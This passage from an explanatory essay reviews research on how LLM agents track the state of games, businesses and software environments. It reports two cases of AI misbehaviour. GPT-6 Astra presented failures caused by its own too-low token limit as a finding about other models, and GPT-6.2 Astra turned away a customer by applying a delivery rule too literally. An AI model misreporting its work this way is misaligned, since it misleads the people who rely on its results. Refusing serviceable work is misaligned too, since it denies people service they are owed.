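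Agents also don't always improve with practice. A summary in *The future of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that frontier models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers and scored far below expert humans. Epoch published the result in July 2026, two months before Astra's release, so newer models may do better. Still, an agent that is good at building a model of a game during one run could be poor at improving it across runs.

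### Acting on a false belief

When an agent writes down its reasoning, the record of a failed run can show what it believed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff examined 160 replays of two earlier models that had scored below 1%. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule it could use. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring to reproduce the target picture.

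Opus cleared the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, even though it wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character. The mistake did not matter on that level, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus instead tried to fill each target by clicking on it, and it never recovered.

The cause of this failure is unusually clear because Opus had stated its theory, the staff knew the real rule, and the theory explains the clicks on the second level. Lost context is an unlikely explanation, since Opus carried its theory over to the second level. Opus was wrong about what a click does (the update rule f), not about where anything was, so even a perfect record of the current state would not have corrected the error. Its success on the first level also shows that an agent can finish a task with a false model of it.

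Another game, ar25, is harder to interpret. Opus quickly understood that movements were mirrored and cleared the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but later turned to imaginary rules about punching holes. It may have abandoned the correct idea for a worse one, or it may have lost the idea when the harness deleted the reasoning that contained it. Replaying the game with the reasoning kept would help decide between these explanations.

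*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, tested other language models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them.

Astra counted the missing answers but misidentified their cause. It treated an effect of its own setting as evidence about the models, much as the imitator in the slot-machine experiment treated its own pulls as evidence about the machines. The low limit and the empty answers establish the cause of the failures, but they don't show why Astra missed it. Astra may have lost track of the limit by the time it read the results, or it may have had the number in its context and not connected it to the failures.

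### Businesses that lose money

Long trials in the real world give agents more chances to lose track of what is happening, but the results are even harder to interpret. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent could hire staff and order stock, while people served the customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu.

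Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot past orders once they had left its context. That would explain repeat purchases, but not the tomatoes, which would have been a mistake even the first time. The gloves could fit her explanation if the agent placed many small orders, but not if it placed one enormous order. Testing her suggestion would require checking each repeated order against what was in the agent's context when it placed the order.

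Andon Labs later gave stronger models more freedom in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial in which agents invented and ran 15 online businesses. All of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five businesses each for 77 hours, starting with $1,000 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away a customer it could have served. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business.

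One of these two models was too cautious and the other paid too much to attract customers. Neither seems to have failed because it forgot what it had done. Gemini 4 Neon, which lost $256 per business, promised customers things it didn't yet have. It may have falsely believed it could deliver them, or it may not have checked. Even a well-informed human owner might not make a profit in 77 hours, so the losses alone are weak evidence about how well any of the three models understood the state of its business.

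Epoch AI found similar results when it tested models on its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement. Fable, for instance, crammed too much into a chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style. That is a failure of taste, which a better record of the state would not fix. Epoch had already removed one simple charting task because Fable usually did it acceptably, so the average leaves out some of what the models can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including those two, met the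 standard.

### Telling a lost state from a bad plan

One way to isolate the problem is to measure the agent's beliefs directly. Singh (2026), in *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, compares the true state s_t with the agent's written summary of it, ŝ_t. The drift D(s_t, ŝ_t) is the share of facts that are missing from the summary or wrong in it. Adding this up over a run of T steps gives the cumulative drift

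Δ_T = D(s_1, ŝ_1) + D(s_2, ŝ_2) + … + D(s_T, ŝ_T).

An agent that has one fact in four wrong for eight steps, and everything right otherwise, has a cumulative drift of 2.

The measure is useful, but Singh's experiment with it shows very little. The agent was Gemma 2B, a very small model by current standards, and the environments changed in ways that its observations didn't always show. No agent could reliably keep up with such changes. A longer context made no difference, as we should expect if the missing facts were never in the text. Every run failed, so there were no successes to compare, and coherence was measured only by the length of the reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't support Singh's conclusion that drift is enough to make an agent fail even when its reasoning remains coherent, or his broader claim that natural language is structurally unsuited to representing an agent's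 state.

A better test would intervene in a run that is about to go wrong. Suppose the café's agent is about to order more gloves. Researchers could copy the run at that point and give one copy a correct list of past orders and current stock. If the agent places the order anyway, it has a problem with judgement. If it stops, the missing information probably mattered. Any mention of stock might make the agent more careful, so another copy should get only a reminder to think about stock before ordering.

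For successful runs, researchers need to do the opposite and take information away. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison did this with the model's reasoning and history. Researchers could also stop a coding agent from rereading its files or running tests for twenty steps, then check whether its edits still fit together. If the edits did, the agent must have worked out the state of the files from its own earlier edits. The test would not show whether it had done so like Bea or like Carl.

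## Experiments that add explicit state, prediction training or recurrence

If an agent fails because it has lost track of the state, giving it the state should help. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, tried this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The best next move depends only on where the disks are now. In one version, the prompt contained the full history of moves. In another, a summary of at most 25 tokens replaced the history, and the model itself rewrote it after every move. In a third, the researchers took the exact arrangement from the puzzle's software. The table gives the average share of disks on the goal peg at the end, for three open models from 2024 and early 2025:

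| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Giving DeepSeek-R1 the exact state closed only about a third of the gap between its score and a perfect one. The rest of its failures must have another cause, such as choosing bad moves from an arrangement it could read. The smallest model couldn't use the exact state at all.

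The puzzle displays the position of every disk on every turn, so the prompt with the full history already contained the current arrangement. Even the gains therefore don't show that a state was missing. The summary mainly removed old arrangements that the model might have confused with the current one. In a separate set of runs, summaries also raised the scores of stronger models, from 0.81 to 0.98 for Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) and from 0.66 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B (2024).

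Results were more mixed in Messenger, a grid game in which the agent must collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. Summaries raised DeepSeek-R1 14B's score from 0.53 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.28 to 0.22. DeepSeek-R1 wandered back and forth without summaries. Its summaries included notes such as "Agent moves north toward the dog to get the message", which record an intention as well as a fact. As with the notes in Potapov's mazes, the improvement may come from remembering the plan or from the extra computation.

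The format of the state also affected performance. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 on the Tower of Hanoi when sentences described the pegs, 0.27 when the prompt used a JSON-like dictionary, and 0.22 when it used a matrix. Some models treated −1, which marked an empty place in the matrix, as a disk. An agent can therefore have a correct, explicit state in its context and do worse than it would with a plain description, although newer models have had much more training on code and may read such formats better.

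### How one wrong entry persists

In another set of games, weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, then stopped early because they treated the game as finished. A written state carries such mistakes into later steps along with correct information.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system that uses one language model to simulate an environment for another. The acting agent sends a command, and the simulator has to return what the real environment would return. It therefore has to keep track of changes that produce no output. For example, deleting a file usually prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file must fail.

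Trace2Env keeps these facts in an explicit record. After each command, the simulator proposes a reply and a list of changes to the record, and a program tests the changes on a copy before accepting them. When the system starts from an existing history, a state tracker builds the record from what the environment actually returned. The tracker is instructed to make as few changes as possible, add only what the observations support, and treat a missing entry as unknown. It must not delete an entry just because a later observation doesn't mention it, which matches McCarthy's presumption that things generally remain as they were.

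The example comes from the household game ALFWorld. An agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table and was already carrying box 2. It typed a command beginning with `put`, but the game only accepts `move` for this action, so nothing happened. A simulator without an explicit record replied that the box was now on the table. The table shows how the simulated game then diverged from the real one:

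| Command | Agent really holds | Really on the table | Agent holds in the simulation | On the table in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | box 2 | neither box | box 2 | neither box |
| Put box 2 on the table | box 2 | neither box | nothing | box 2 |
| Take box 3 from the dresser | box 2 | neither box | box 3 | box 2 |
| Put box 3 on the table | box 2 | neither box | nothing | boxes 2 and 3 |

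The reply to the second command was consistent with the agent having empty hands, and it was wrong only because the earlier mistake had emptied them. The simulator then accepted another invalid `put` command and announced that the agent had completed the task.

After the first command, Trace2Env returned a message that nothing had happened, and its record still showed the agent carrying box 2. The agent checked its inventory, asked for help, found the right command and finished the task.

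Long and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 ALFWorld tasks. They replayed the commands from each simulated game in the real one, a test they took from *From Word to World*, a 2026 paper on language models as simulators. The agent solved 93% of the tasks when it played the real game. In the simulation without a record, it seemed to solve 97%, but only 3% of its command sequences worked in the real game. With Trace2Env, it seemed to solve 88%, and 85% of its command sequences worked in the real game.

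The explicit record may have contributed little to this result. Trace2Env also had a handbook compiled by a language model from 40 successful games, which gave it evidence of which commands work. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object somewhere, so a simulator that wrongly accepts `put` could ruin nearly all of them. Long and colleagues did not test the record separately in ALFWorld.

When GPT-5.6 Sol made single predictions of a terminal's output, removing the state tracking lowered its score from 64.89 to 63.91 out of 100. The average difference was 0.97 with a standard error of 0.78, so the true effect could be zero. The model had the complete real history in its context and could look back for whatever it needed. The state record should matter more when a program has cut the history, or when the model has only its own earlier replies to work from.

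A simulator can also look up facts in the real environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) lets a language model query live data without changing it and decide after each answer what to read next. For example, a customer's record may name an account, the account may point to a policy, and the policy may contain the exception that determines the outcome. If there are K possibilities at each of D such links, this method needs at most D + 1 reads, while a method that must choose all its reads in advance may need close to K^D. With ten possibilities and three links, that is at most four reads, compared with roughly a thousand.

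With GPT-5.4 as the simulator, agents that made one simulated attempt per task solved 49% of the shop tasks in τ-bench when the simulator could check live data, and 5% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Checking the data helped substantially, but the simulator still has to keep track of state changes itself, because the live data can't include the effects of actions that the agent has only imagined.

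### Learning what stays the same

A system can also learn from its wrong predictions. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called WorldEvolver, in which the agent drafts an action and a language model predicts what will follow. If the prediction seems reliable enough, the agent sees it and may choose a different action. The system then compares the prediction with the actual result.

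To do this, it breaks both texts into short facts, such as "fridge 1 is open". If the facts differ, a language model looks for a general rule about what should have stayed the same, such as "Examining an object does not move it." McCarthy and Hayes needed a clause like this for every combination of action and fact. WorldEvolver writes one only after a mistake shows it is needed, so it can use far fewer. Each rule has a score that goes up when later observations support it and down when they contradict it. If the score falls to zero, the system drops the rule from the prompt.

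WorldEvolver also stores every action with its result and retrieves the five past actions whose wording is most similar to the new one. The table shows how often the whole prediction matched the game's reply word for word, in percent:

| Model and game | No memory | Rules only | Past results only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld | 3.6 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B, ScienceWorld | 0.4 | 2.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
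| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | 1.6 | 2.0 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ScienceWorld | 0.6 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 2.7 | 6.7 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 7.6 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

Past results account for most of the improvement. The rules added 17 points for Gemma 4 26B in ScienceWorld, a game about school science experiments, but much less elsewhere. Part of the improvement must come from learning how the games phrase their replies, since a factually correct prediction still fails this test if it uses different words. On a measure of similarity in meaning, Gemma 4 26B improved much less, from 67.9 to 80.1 in ALFWorld with both kinds of memory.

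Past results can also mislead the model. In one case, it had to predict what would happen when an agent tried to take a soap bottle from a bin. The retrieved examples included a successful attempt to take a bottle from a shelf, and the model predicted success, but nothing happened.

Better predictions hardly improved the agents. With WorldEvolver's predictions, an agent based on Gemma 4 26B solved 35 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, up from 32, and 47 of 90 ScienceWorld tasks, up from 40. An agent based on GPT-5.4 mini solved two more tasks in ALFWorld and two fewer in ScienceWorld, differences that could easily be due to chance. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

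The researchers then cleared the memory regularly to see how much the accumulated experience mattered. In ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 26B's exact predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the agents' success fell by only about one percentage point. A wrong forecast does no harm if the agent would have chosen the same action anyway, or if it can recover after seeing the real result. The forecasts that Gemma's agents saw changed their next action only 5% to 17% of the time. The researchers suggest that WorldEvolver did not improve GPT-5.4 mini's results because the model could already work out most effects from its own knowledge and the history.

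### Training a model to predict what happens next

Notes and rules change what the model reads. Prediction training changes the model itself. The team behind *Qwen-AgentWorld* used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to predict environments' replies, one at a time and without using any tools. They then tested the same model as an agent, with no further training:

| Test | Before | After |
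|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work in a terminal) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

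The prediction training included no data of the kinds used in the last three tests, so practice in the same domain can't easily explain those gains. But they could come from the reinforcement learning itself. Predicting a terminal's output takes careful reasoning through a long text and following detailed instructions, which an agent needs to do whether or not it has a good model of the terminal. The team didn't compare this training with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on another task, such as solving mathematics problems.

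Another of the team's experiments makes the general explanation more plausible. They trained a related model to predict only terminal output, and its score for predicting search results rose from 20.2 to 32.0, with much of the change in the first ten training steps. Terminal sessions contain little information about what a search engine will return, so the model was probably learning to use knowledge it already had.

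The model's reasoning gives more direct evidence of better prediction. In some steps on Terminal-Bench, the model wrote down what it expected before acting. These forecasts were right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after it, though the two versions may have made them at different kinds of steps. One task was to fix a mail server that was rejecting messages. The untrained version thought the server chose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routes and ran out of time. The trained version knew that the server checked the recipient first, and it added the missing recipients. Its advantage was a better account of how mail servers work (the update rule f) rather than a better record of what had happened to this server.

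Simulated practice can also improve an agent by changing its habits. The Qwen team trained a search agent in fictional worlds, where their model generated the search results and, by design, left the full answer out of the short previews. This agent scored 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for one trained with a real search engine. It learned to open about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5, while the other agent's number fell to 1.5. At least part of its advantage therefore came from looking things up, which reduces the need for a good internal state.

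### Predicting and acting in the same model

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, compared prediction training with ordinary training for reward in one environment. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, and ALFWorld. The prediction training rewarded the model when its forecast was close in meaning to the real result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

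| Training | Tasks similar to the training tasks | Less familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 15.6 |
| Prediction | 33.6 | 31.8 |
| Reward for completing tasks | 84.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction, then reward | 87.0 | 81.8 |

Prediction training before reward training added 2.4 points on familiar tasks and 9.9 on less familiar ones. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned how the household works and could use that knowledge where its usual responses no longer worked. But the model with prediction training also had more training in total, and the researchers did not give another model the same amount of additional reward training instead.

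They also trained one copy of the model to predict and another with rewards for completing tasks, then merged the changes to the two copies' weights. With the best of three merging methods, the merged model solved 83.2% of tasks on average, compared with 78.3% for the copy trained only for reward. So the prediction training helped even when it did not come before the reward training. The prediction copy had also practised in ALFWorld, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the household from that of extra experience there.

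The kind of prediction training mattered a lot. When the researchers trained the model to reproduce the environment's replies token by token and then trained it for reward, it solved only 60.8% of tasks, fewer than it did without prediction training. They suggest that this method taught the model surface patterns in the text.

Success also didn't require better predictions. Training only for reward raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 78.3% but made the model worse at predicting the environment's next reply than it was at the start. The decline may partly reflect style, because the test measured the probability the model gave to the reply's exact words, without letting it reason first. When the model was trained on prediction first, it kept most of its improvement in prediction after the reward training.

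Xu and colleagues compared how the two training stages changed the model's weights to see whether both taught it the same thing. A change to a layer's weights makes the layer respond to certain features of its input by adding something to its output. The researchers took the 500 most important output directions of the prediction training in each set of weights and removed them from the changes made by the later reward training. Success did not fall. When they kept only the part of the reward training's changes that responded to the 500 most important input features from the prediction training, the model still solved 83.6% of familiar tasks and 79.7% of less familiar ones. The two stages thus taught the model to use similar information in different ways. The analysis doesn't show whether this information includes a running record of where things are, because nobody probed the model for one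 during a game.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on examples that contained forecasts, then used reinforcement learning. The model learned to write forecasts in the right form, but they were often wrong.

They got better results by adding forecasts to a large body of agent records at an earlier stage of training. A language model wrote these forecasts after reading what actually happened later in each record. In the final stage, the agent also had to state its probability q of succeeding, and received a reward of

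I − (q − I)²,

where I is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that says 90% receives 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. If its true chance of success is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q equals p. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence in this part of the reward. The full method did better than the other kinds of training they tried on search and mathematics problems. An agent's written forecast is thus weak evidence of a world model unless someone checks how often such forecasts come true.

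### Passing a state along inside the network

Recurrent layers change the network's design, so that it can carry a state forward without writing anything down. In the linear form that is common in large language models, a layer computes

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + b_t,

where s_t is a list of numbers, and the layer works out the table of multipliers A_t and the addition b_t from the current token. The same layer can use the new state at the next token, so the state doesn't have to climb the layers.

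This can make training slow. If a recurrent layer used an arbitrary rule f, the computer would have to apply the rule to one token after another, not to all of them at once. For a text of 32,768 tokens, that means 32,768 successive steps. The linear form avoids this, because two updates in a row make another update of the same form:

s_{t+1} = A_{t+1}A_t s_{t−1} + (A_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}).

The computer can therefore combine updates in pairs, as with Ana's eight swaps, and finish the whole text in 15 rounds.

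But multiplying large tables takes a lot of computation, so designers usually restrict A_t, and some restrictions prevent the layer from tracking swaps. In the simplest designs, the layer multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. It can keep, shrink or replace a number, but it can't move the number from place 1 to place 2. Adding a few more such layers doesn't solve the problem for lists of every length, unless the two complexity classes behind the limit on fixed-depth transformers turn out to be the same.

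Another common design, the delta rule, does let numbers in the state affect one another. It uses

A_t = I − βkkᵀ,

where I is the table that leaves everything unchanged, k is a direction of length one, and β controls the size of the change. Suppose places 1 and 2 hold the numbers 3 and 7, and k points along the difference between the two places. With β = 1, both places end up with 5, and the layer has lost track of which number was where. With β = 2, they hold 7 and 3, which is a perfect swap. Designs that keep β between 0 and 1 therefore can't swap the two numbers with this rule. They also can't toggle a lock by changing a number's sign, which β = 2 would do.

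According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out changes such as allowing β to reach 2. Even with this change, one update makes only one swap, and some rearrangements of five objects need four swaps. A model that reads a whole rearrangement in one token would have to apply several updates for that token.

A layer that can carry a state must still learn to do so, and Allchin's small recurrent networks often failed to learn this from reward alone. A transformer that tracks swaps less well than a recurrent model of the same size may still have a state. It may have been combining events in pairs and run out of layers.

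Some other designs feed the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer in place of a written token. Like written reasoning, this lets the network run all its layers again on what it has just computed. But people can't read the vector directly, and training again has to run the steps in order.

A recurrent state has a fixed size, however long the record becomes, so the layer must eventually discard details that may be needed later. Hybrid models such as Olmo Hybrid therefore keep some attention layers, which can still access earlier text. Such a model could keep a running state, as Bea does, for a lock that background jobs keep toggling, and look back at the text, as Carl does, for a setting that the user stated once, hundreds of steps earlier.
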